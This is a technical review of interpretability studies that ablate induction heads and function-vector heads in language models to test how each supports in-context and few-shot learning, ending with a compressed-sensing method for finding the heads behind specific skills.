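Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, from one-layer models trained for the study to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all in models of six layers or fewer with 12 heads per layer. They used pattern-preserving zero ablation and measured the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each time. Because they ablated every head in turn, they could compare each induction head with all the other heads instead of a random sample.

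In the small models without feed-forward networks, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, measured by the token-loss difference, from the time they formed until the end of training. Each head's contribution is easy to isolate because these models' final scores are nearly a sum of one term per head plus a term that depends only on the current token. With attention patterns fixed, ablating a head removes exactly the terms that contain it.

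This sum no longer holds in models with feed-forward networks, and Olsson and colleagues give two ways in which ablation can then mislead. Removing a head may disrupt a feed-forward network by shifting its input, even if the head had no useful function. Or the feed-forward network may rely on two heads but work fairly well with either, so removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. They conclude that induction heads clearly contribute to in-context learning in these models, but consider the evidence that these heads supply most of it only suggestive.

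A few results did not fit the pattern. In a six-layer model with feed-forward networks, ablating one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from ablating the others. In a six-layer model without feed-forward networks, ablating one head that was not an induction head changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the formation of induction heads.

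Heads in the full-size models were not ablated, because doing so would have taken too much computation. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters $N$, and each ablation takes time proportional to $N$, so ablating every head takes time proportional to about $N^{4/3}$. A model a thousand times larger therefore needs about ten thousand times the computation.

For large models, the argument rests mainly on timing. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads appeared in the same window, in every model with more than one layer. But Olsson and colleagues point out that both changes could have a common cause. Layers may have learned to use each other's outputs at that point, which would make induction possible along with other mechanisms.

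### Why removing other heads raised the score

Ablating most of the other heads *increased* in-context learning, as the token-loss difference measures it. This sounds as if damage had improved the model, but it follows from how the measure works. If $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token, then

$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

An ablation can raise $D$ by making the 500th token easier to predict or by making the 50th token harder. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the 50th token became harder. A model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from a repetition earlier in the text. If an ablation weakens general prediction, the model loses accuracy everywhere, but it loses less late in the text, where it has more earlier material to use.

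The following losses are invented to show the possibilities:

| Invented example | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary head off | 2.75 | 2.28 | 0.47 |
| Induction head off | 2.62 | 2.50 | 0.12 |
| Model destroyed | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 |

Turning off an ordinary head makes the model worse at both positions but improves its score. The last row is a model that gives equal probability to each of the 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary used in these experiments. This model has lost all its abilities, but $D$ alone would show only a complete loss of in-context learning.

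Mild damage from removing other heads usually raised $D$, so mild general damage is a poor explanation for the fall in $D$ after removing induction heads. Severe general damage would lower $D$, but removing one head seldom causes it. Reporting the two losses separately would show whether it did here.

The measure also misses much of what makes large models good at using a prompt. After induction heads form, $D$ is about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues found that the larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so comparing the 50th and 500th tokens does not capture it.

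### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, a Chinese open model with 48 layers of 48 heads. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and ablated the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over ordinary English sentences from a standard dataset.

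As a control, they ablated random heads, matching the number of ablated induction heads in each layer. This guards against the possibility that the induction heads matter only because of their depth in the model. They averaged the control results over three random draws.

The first tests were abstract. The model had to label sequences as "Foo" or "Bar" after seeing labelled examples. In one task, "Foo" meant a repeated pair such as X H X H, and "Bar" meant random letters. In another, the model had to separate pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). No example shared a word with the query in the same role, so a head that only matched identical words would not help. For the query "mango shark", "mango monkey" could not be an example.

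Without examples, the models were right about half the time on two-way tasks. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% off | Random 1% off | Top 3% off | Random 3% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated pair (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, repeated last letter (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama, mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
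| Llama, fruit and animal | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, repeated pair | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, fruit and animal | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

On the repeated-pair task, Llama scored 41.3 points above chance. Removing ten induction heads eliminated about three quarters of that margin, while removing ten random heads eliminated about an eighth. Removing 31 heads eliminated 96% of the margin when they were induction heads and 28% when they were random. The gap is large in both cases, although removing random heads was no longer harmless at 31.

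The fruit-and-animal task was more robust to ablation. With five examples, ablating the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%, but with ten examples it lost only 3.2 points. The extra examples evidently offset much of the loss, at least until the ablation reached 3%. InternLM2 lost less than Llama on most of these tasks, and its accuracy on repeated pairs hardly changed between 1% and 3%. But on a harder version with four labels and 20 examples, ablating 3% lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%, while ablating random heads lowered it to 73.1%.

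### Few-shot against zero-shot accuracy

Crosbie and Shutova then turned to ordinary language tasks such as judging sentiment, answering yes-or-no questions and detecting hate speech. A model can often do these without examples, so they looked at how much the examples helped:

$$\text{benefit} = \mathrm{Acc}_{10\text{-shot}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{0\text{-shot}}$$

Intact Llama scored 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten on the SUBJ dataset, where the task is to decide whether a sentence expresses an opinion. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads cut this 22.1-point gain by 64%, while ablating random heads cut it by 12%. The score without examples didn't fall, but it was already near chance.

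When examples in the prompt help only a little, the percentage drop in their benefit can exaggerate the effect of ablation. On SST-2, a film-review sentiment test, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did slightly worse with examples than without. But the benefit had been only 2.2 points, and ten-shot accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.5%.

One exception was ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, where ablating 1% of induction heads did not reduce Llama's benefit from examples, while ablating random heads cut it by about a quarter. Another was InternLM2 on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Ablating 3% of heads at random reduced the benefit more than ablating induction heads did, partly because the random ablation had raised zero-shot accuracy. Llama gained nothing from examples on WSC, so Crosbie and Shutova left that task out for Llama. They also left out two tasks for InternLM2.

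The clearest evidence that the loss is specific comes from a change of labels. Crosbie and Shutova replaced meaningful answers such as "Positive" and "Yes" with "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could learn what the labels stood for only from the examples. Llama's ten-shot accuracy on the three tasks where it could still beat chance was:

| Task | Labels | Intact | Top 1% off | Random 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
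| Sentiment (SST-2) | Positive/Negative | 94.6% | 92.5% | 94.6% |
| | Foo/Bar | 94.0% | 70.7% | 93.0% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | Yes/No | 80.2% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| | Foo/Bar | 70.3% | 51.4% | 62.3% |
| Opinion (SUBJ) | Yes/No | 74.7% | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| | Foo/Bar | 69.8% | 49.7% | 65.2% |

Ablating the same ten heads barely affected sentiment classification with ordinary labels but lowered the score by 23 points with arbitrary ones. The ablated model could still tell a good review from a bad one, but it had partly lost the ability to learn from the prompt that "Foo" meant "good". InternLM2 showed the same pattern when judging whether one sentence follows from another, with accuracy on arbitrary labels falling from 80.1% to 61.7%. Its sentiment score barely moved even with arbitrary labels (94.1% to 93.4%), so the effect is not uniform across models.

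### Blocking only the induction pattern

Ablating a head removes all its functions, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that losing induction caused it. Crosbie and Shutova therefore left the heads on and blocked particular attention weights. This stopped each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens of its own kind. For the word pairs, the block included words after other words of the same category, but for the letters it covered only labels, line breaks and colons.

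In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced ten-shot accuracy on repeated pairs to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from removing the heads. On the fruit-and-animal task, accuracy was 82.2% after blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads and 69.4% after removing those heads, so they seem to have contributed something else to that task as well.

In InternLM2, blocking the pattern usually reduced accuracy more than ablating the heads. On repeated pairs at 3%, accuracy was 61.2% with blocking and 72.5% with ablation. This is probably because softmax redistributes the blocked weight over the remaining tokens, so the head adds information from the wrong places, whereas mean ablation adds a fixed average.

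The test links the damage to where these heads attend, but it does not show how they find the example labels. The block stops the heads from reading the labels at all, so it would also impair a head that found them by a different rule. Crosbie and Shutova did not apply the same block to random heads or block an equal number of unrelated positions in the induction heads, either of which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing attention in general. They ran the test only on the abstract tasks.

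### Context-matching heads

Simple induction fails when a token has had several different successors. In "I visited San Antonio and San Francisco", the word after "San" depends on which city is meant. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, by Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), examines how models handle such cases.

The tests used random tokens in blocks such as (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, b, a), repeated in random order. Because c comes before a in the second block and before b in the third, a model has to identify the current block to predict what follows c. Three Qwen2.5 models learned to do this from the sequence alone. Some of their induction heads in later layers attended mostly to successors of the current token from the right kind of block, while others in earlier layers attended to all its successors regardless of block.

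Saanum and colleagues set the output of every induction head to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads made little difference.

They then looked for the heads that supply the context. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's output whether the current block was the same as the previous one. They called the heads where this worked well context-matching heads, and ablated those whose classifiers were more than 85% accurate. Prediction accuracy dropped sharply, far more than when they ablated random heads, and the remaining induction heads attended to the right successors less often.

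In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ablating a single head separated basic induction from the use of context to choose among successors. Head L13H4 attends from each token to the previous one, and L14H3 is an induction head in the next layer. With L13H4 ablated, L14H3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed the current token before, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right context. Other heads presumably still supplied the simple previous-token information. The ablation was unusually precise because it left basic induction mostly intact, but Saanum and colleagues measured this selectivity only in the attention pattern of one head, not across the model's other abilities.

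### How few heads it takes

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, repeated the letter and word-pair tasks in Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. They set the attention weights of the chosen heads to zero, and they measured recall, the share of a class that the model labels correctly, separately for sequences with and without the pattern.

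Ablating one induction head had little effect. Ablating 3% of heads (31) reduced recall on sequences with the pattern by 75 to 77 points on the letter tasks and by 53 and 63 points on the two word-pair tasks. In one passage, Doan and colleagues attribute this collapse to removing three or more heads, but the figures they quote match their results for 3% of heads, and their conclusion describes only a modest effect at 1%. It is therefore safer to conclude that a collapse takes about 30 of the 1,024 heads.

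Recall on sequences *without* the pattern went up on every task, by between 3 and 38 points. The ablated model was answering "Bar" more often, which helps on one class and hurts on the other. The two classes are equal in size, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{pattern}} + \Delta_{\text{non-pattern}}\right)$$

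This gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(-76.7 + 14.5) \approx -31$ points for repeated pairs and about $-19$ for mirrored letters. Part of the collapse is therefore a shift in which label the model favours.

Doan and colleagues compared induction heads with repetition neurons, units in the feed-forward networks whose activity rises when a text starts to repeat. Switching off 250 of these neurons in the last fifth of the layers cut recall on the pattern class by 38 to 68 points. Switching off both the neurons and the induction heads cut recall by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks, while switching off random neurons and heads together had almost no effect.

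They interpret this as a cascade in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. The joint result fits this interpretation only loosely. If all the neurons' useful input came through the ablated heads, switching off the neurons as well should have caused no further damage. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also receive pattern information from elsewhere, or that heads beyond those 31 were involved.

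Doan and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes produced malformed answers after the ablation, and they concluded that removing induction heads easily breaks this model. Qwen2.5-7B behaved more smoothly. Crosbie and Shutova could not have seen this failure because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model that would have produced nonsense still received a score. Zero ablation may also be harsher than the mean ablation they used, which would account for some of the difference.

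### Controls the studies ran and controls they left out

Random heads are a fairly weak comparison. The pruning experiments showed that most heads in a large model are barely needed for any given test, so removing almost any set of important heads will do more damage than removing a random set. Excluding related heads from the control widens this gap. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* draws its random heads from outside the 300 highest induction scores, which leaves out many heads that might matter. A stricter test compares induction heads with another group that is important for learning from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt did this with function-vector heads and concluded that these matter more for few-shot accuracy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same result for three further models.

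The larger omission is a broad set of unrelated tests. The closest thing to one is the zero-shot accuracy in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, on the tasks where Llama does well without examples:

| Llama-3-8B, no examples in the prompt | Intact | Top 3% off | Random 3% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.4% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.8% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 71.1% | 66.4% | 71.5% |
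| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 70.0% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

Removing 31 induction heads lowered scores on the four tasks by at most 4.7 points, and removing random heads did more harm on two of them, sentiment and yes-or-no questions. Scores on the ten-shot abstract tasks fell by 30 to 40 points, so this is good evidence of selectivity. But all four tests offer two possible answers, and none requires the model to calculate, recall facts unaided or write a paragraph. Doan and colleagues checked sentiment and translation after ablating repetition neurons, and found that removing those in the last layers damaged translation badly, but they did not run the same checks after ablating induction heads. Saanum and colleagues tested their ablated models only on the artificial sequences.

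Crosbie and Shutova chose which heads to ablate based on how the heads behaved on repeated random text, but did not test whether the ablated models could still repeat such text. Circuit studies examine how much copying survives the loss of induction heads.

Even an ablation that removed only induction would probably impair more than copying. Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that all scored at least 0.75 on prefix matching. One copied text word for word. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier versions whose translation should come next. The third was tested on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing.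 Olsson and colleagues did not ablate these heads, so they did not test how much translation or classification would suffer without them.

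## Controlled comparisons: induction heads against function-vector heads

Random heads are a weak control for induction heads, and function-vector heads are a stronger one. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified these heads, which carry a compact representation, called a function vector, of the task that the examples demonstrate.

### Function vectors and the function-vector score

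The idea of function vectors began with a test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues gave it many prompts that paired words with their opposites, recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 12, and averaged the recordings. They then gave the model a new word, with no examples or instructions, and added the average at the same layer. The model answered with the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

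To find the heads that supply this information, they scrambled the examples. A correct prompt might be "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". Shuffling the answers gives "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", which tells the model much less about the task. They then tested each head as follows:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the right answer.
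3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record the probability again.

The function-vector score of head $h$ is the gain from step 2 to step 3, averaged over shuffled prompts $\tilde p$ and tasks $t$:

$$S_{FV}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde p}\Big[ f\big(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] \Big]$$

Here $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the head's average output for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. If inserting the head's average raises the probability of "late" from 0.10 to 0.16 on a shuffled prompt, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt.

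In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues picked the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448. Adding up the ten average outputs for a task gives its function vector. They inserted this vector about a third of the way up the model and measured accuracy on six tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Same, with function vector | No examples | Same, with function vector |
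|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly after ten correct examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The scores with shuffled examples start fairly high because a model can sometimes guess the task even when every pair is wrong, for example by inferring translation from a list of French words.

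A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues rebuilt the antonym vector from the 100 tokens it most strongly promotes, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. The vectors also lose their effect when inserted in late layers, which suggests that they specify the task and that later layers perform it. If so, removing the heads that carry the vector would remove this cue, but the model could still translate or form plurals when something else prompts it to.

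All of this evidence comes from inserting head outputs, which can't show whether the model needs those heads in ordinary use. Testing that requires ablating them.

### Two rankings in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Seven were from Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training, four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2 7B. They scored every head on both measures and counted the top 2% on each as the model's induction heads and function-vector heads.

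In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was between 5 and 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20, so that overlap is one to three heads, compared with less than half a head expected by chance. The smallest model has only 48 heads and one head in each group, so a lack of overlap there is weak evidence that the groups are distinct.

The two scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore remove many heads that also carry function vectors, so any harm could come from the loss of either induction or function vectors.

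### Ablation with exclusion

To separate induction heads from function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they took the heads with the highest induction scores but skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score. They removed function-vector heads the same way, skipping the top 2% by induction score. For example, to remove 3% of 1,024 heads in the induction ablation, they would take the 31 heads with the highest induction scores outside the 20 or so protected function-vector heads.

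They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. They had computed the function-vector scores on 26 other tasks, so they did not test the heads on the tasks used to choose them.

Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads did the most harm, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. The function-vector and induction curves converged as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

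When the top function-vector heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still clearly hurt it. The gap was wider in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the damage in the unrestricted test came from heads that serve both mechanisms. They report that the findings hold when a removed head's output is replaced with zeros or with the output of another random head, instead of the mean.

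This is the best-controlled comparison available, but it favours the function-vector ranking, because the function-vector score already measures how far a head changes the answers to few-shot questions. The induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Protecting the top function-vector heads therefore protects heads already known to affect few-shot answers. The experiment shows that heads which do induction and little else are not needed for these tasks. It does not show whether the induction done by the mixed heads matters, because it never removes that behaviour separately.

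Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They argue against this because removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still hurts performance. This is good evidence that a function-vector head can be useful without induction, but weaker evidence about the heads that do both.

### The measure, the heads and the size of the model

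The result appeared to contradict two earlier claims, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning (Olsson and colleagues) and that they are essential to few-shot learning (Crosbie and Shutova). Yin and Steinhardt attribute different parts of the conflict to the measure of in-context learning, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and model size.

The choice of measure matters most and largely resolves the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, whose claim was about the token-loss difference. When Yin and Steinhardt applied the same ablations and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, the order reversed. In models of 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads lowered the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank with scale. In the smallest models, neither ablation differed clearly from removing random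 heads. Olsson and colleagues' claim can therefore still stand if "in-context learning" means predicting late tokens better than early ones.

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure doesn't explain their result. The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads is the more likely cause, because they ranked heads by prefix matching alone. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without excluding the overlapping ones, they also found that this did more harm than removing random heads, but they disagree with Crosbie and Shutova about what those heads were doing.

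Crosbie and Shutova's stronger test, blocking the induction pattern, doesn't resolve this either. Todd and colleagues found that the heads carrying function vectors attend mainly to the example outputs when the model is about to answer. The block covers those positions, so it would disable a function-vector head too.

Model size helps explain the early findings. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, and Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in models with at most six layers. But Crosbie and Shutova used models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, larger than any in Yin and Steinhardt's study. If function-vector heads become more important than induction heads as models grow, induction heads should have mattered less in these larger models.

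### Abstract patterns

The remaining difference is the kind of task. Crosbie and Shutova found large losses on letter patterns with arbitrary labels, while most of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks are of another sort, such as translating a word, capitalising its first letter or naming a person's occupation. Only one task is listed as abstract classification in a later study that reuses the set. An average over 19 tasks could hide a collapse in performance on one of them.

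Crosbie and Shutova can still claim that large models need the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores to learn arbitrary labels for abstract patterns. To claim that prefix matching is the reason, they would need to repeat the ablation on their letter patterns while leaving the function-vector heads intact, and none of the studies compared here reports that test. Yin and Steinhardt can claim that models can still do word-level few-shot tasks without the purely inductive heads. Doan and colleagues also lend some support to this difference between kinds of pattern, suggesting that a model can make up for a few missing induction heads when a pattern depends on word meaning.

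### Training models that learn to copy less

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the scores through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The reverse never happened. They speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

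Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared. This is some evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot accuracy, at least early on, but ablating a fully trained model can't show which heads it needed earlier in training.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened in training instead. They trained one 1-billion-parameter model as usual and a second, called HAPAX, without any training signal at positions where induction could have predicted the token, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and HAPAX only 13.3%. A third model that ignored an equal number of randomly chosen positions scored 93.5%, so HAPAX's low score came from which positions it ignored, not how many.

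They then tested both models on 34 tasks that Todd and colleagues call abstractive, where the model must generate an answer instead of picking it out of the prompt, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and HAPAX 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When the examples couldn't include the right answer, HAPAX averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On three sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model scored 39.2% when the answer could appear in the examples and 4.7% when it couldn't, so much of its apparent skill there probably came from copying labels.

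Function-vector heads still formed in HAPAX, and they still mattered for the abstractive tasks. Both models acquired these tasks at about the same time, which counts against the idea that models must develop induction first. It doesn't rule that idea out, because HAPAX still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The accuracies are also low in absolute terms, as expected from a model this small, and the main results come from one random seed.

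The token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model but worsened over training in HAPAX, even though HAPAX was learning the abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only on tokens that induction could not have predicted, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. The original measure therefore mainly tracks the ability to copy.

### A matched-compute test

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the opposite and encouraged copying. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others on natural text plus short drills early in training. Each drill was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens in the same order, in reverse, or in a mixture of the two. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the drills replaced some natural text.

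In the two smaller sizes, the drills produced slightly more induction heads and made them appear in earlier layers. Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. In the largest size, the model trained on natural text alone did best on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. No layer had more than 24 heads, so this comes to one head per layer, or about 30 of the 720 heads in the largest model. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, relative to the intact model:

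| Model size | Natural text: induction heads off | Natural text: random heads off | With same-order drills: induction heads off | With same-order drills: random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt more than removing random heads in every case, including in the models trained on the other two kinds of drill. This agrees with Crosbie and Shutova, and with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations that did not exclude function-vector heads. Sabry and Belz did not exclude them either, so their comparison can't distinguish between the two accounts. Some of the 19 tasks also require the model to choose an item from a list in the prompt, where a copying head ought to help. The control is also noisy, since removing random heads from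 the smallest model raised its score by 17%, a larger change than most of the losses in the table.

Removing induction heads reduced performance more in the models trained on natural text than in those trained with drills. Sabry and Belz attribute this to the drills creating spare induction heads that can replace one another. A high prefix-matching score indicates that a head does induction, but it doesn't measure how much the model depends on that head. Copying would be harder to remove from the drilled models, even where the scores are similar.

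### Grown and looped models

The most direct repetition of Yin and Steinhardt's experiment is in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026). Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues compared three models of the 3-billion-parameter class, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its middle layers, after which the copies trained separately. The third was a looped model, which runs one block of eight layers twice in each pass.

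They used the same 19 tasks and exclusion rule. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more. Yin and Steinhardt's main finding therefore also holds in models trained by another group on other data.

But the balance between the two kinds of head depended on how the model was built. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, losing purely inductive heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The finding that removing induction heads does about as little harm as removing random heads can therefore change with how a model is trained. They trained only one copy of each model, though, so some of the difference could be chance.

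In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four layers. Removing only the strongest of them would therefore leave several closely related heads in place.

Kapl and colleagues also reported the loss at each position in a text, which the token-loss difference doesn't show. With 9% of the heads removed, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss on early tokens more than ablating induction heads did, but its effect then stayed roughly level. The effect of ablating induction heads kept growing along the text, and in the grown and looped models it eventually became larger. In the ordinary model, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss more throughout the text.

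Function-vector heads seem to matter little when measured by the token-loss difference because removing them raises the loss by roughly the same amount throughout the text, and that increase cancels out in the subtraction.

### What each removal takes away

Given these results, anyone who wants to delete "in-context learning" from a model needs a narrower target. Ablating induction heads mainly impairs the use of repetition: continuing a sequence seen before, predicting words late in a document and, in the models tested, labelling abstract patterns. The model can still often work out from a few example pairs that it should name capitals. Ablating function-vector heads impairs this ability to infer a task from examples, and leaves most of the strongest induction heads in place.

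Neither induction heads nor function-vector heads account for all of a model's in-context behavior. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept induction" heads that copy whole multi-token concepts, so a model that has lost its token-copying heads may still be able to copy a name or a phrase by its meaning.

Some in-context skills depend on even smaller sets of heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learns off-by-one addition from 16 examples in which every sum is one too high. The intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. With six heads ablated, it gave the correct sum every time. The ablation removed the rule learned from the prompt without harming ordinary addition. The separation is clean, but only between two ways of answering the same question.

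There is less reason to expect such precision from removing function-vector heads. When Kapl and colleagues removed about 50 of them, loss rose at early positions on ordinary educational web text. That text has no worked examples to learn from, so the rise looks like damage to general prediction. Neither they nor Yin and Steinhardt tested the ablated models on tasks without examples, such as factual questions or arithmetic, which could show what other skills were lost.

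## Searching a whole model for the heads behind arithmetic, code, rhyme and retrieval

Bair and colleagues did test their ablated models on unrelated tasks. They start from a skill, as measured by a benchmark, and search the whole model for the few heads it depends on, whereas the studies of induction and function-vector heads start from a mechanism and look for the skills that need it. They did this for mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming in six instruction-following models, three from the Llama family (1 to 8 billion parameters) and three from Qwen 2.5 (3 to 14 billion).

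### A hundred runs in place of five thousand

The direct way to find five important heads is a greedy search. Each round switches off every remaining head in turn, reruns the benchmark, and selects the head whose removal lowers the score most. That head stays off in later rounds. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so five rounds take about 5,100 evaluations. Running only the first round and selecting the five heads whose removal lowers the score most takes 1,024.

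Bair and colleagues use 100 or 200, with the help of compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing for recovering a mostly empty signal from few measurements. Their signal is a list of 1,024 numbers, one per head, giving the change in accuracy when that head is off. They assume that nearly all of these are close to zero. The search goes as follows:

1. Take about 100 questions from the benchmark.
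2. Plan a set of runs, each with a different random 1 to 5% of the heads off. In the version that worked best, every head is off in about the same number of runs.
3. Record the model's accuracy on the 100 questions in each run.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from the list of heads that were off, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.
5. Ablate the five heads with the most negative coefficients together, and test the model on the full benchmark and on unrelated ones.

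Step 4 is a regression known as the lasso. With $M$ runs, it solves

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracies, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in run $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy with every head on, and $x_j$ is the estimated change in accuracy from switching off head $j$. The last term penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so a head gets a non-zero coefficient only if that clearly improves the fit.

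An invented model with eight heads scores 80% intact. It scores 50% with heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 off, 80% with 1, 2, 5 and 6 off, and 50% with 1, 3, 5 and 7 off. Only head 3 was off in both bad runs and on in the good one, so three runs are enough to pick it out of the eight. Heads 4 and 7 could also explain the results if turning off either one lowered the score by 30 points, but that explanation needs two large coefficients instead of one, so it incurs a larger penalty.

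In compressed-sensing theory, the number of ablation runs needed to find the $k$ heads that matter among $N$ grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$. For 5 heads out of 1,024, that is about 27 multiplied by an unknown constant. The theory requires that few heads matter and that their effects add up. Ablation effects don't strictly add up, and Bair and colleagues treat the discrepancy as noise.

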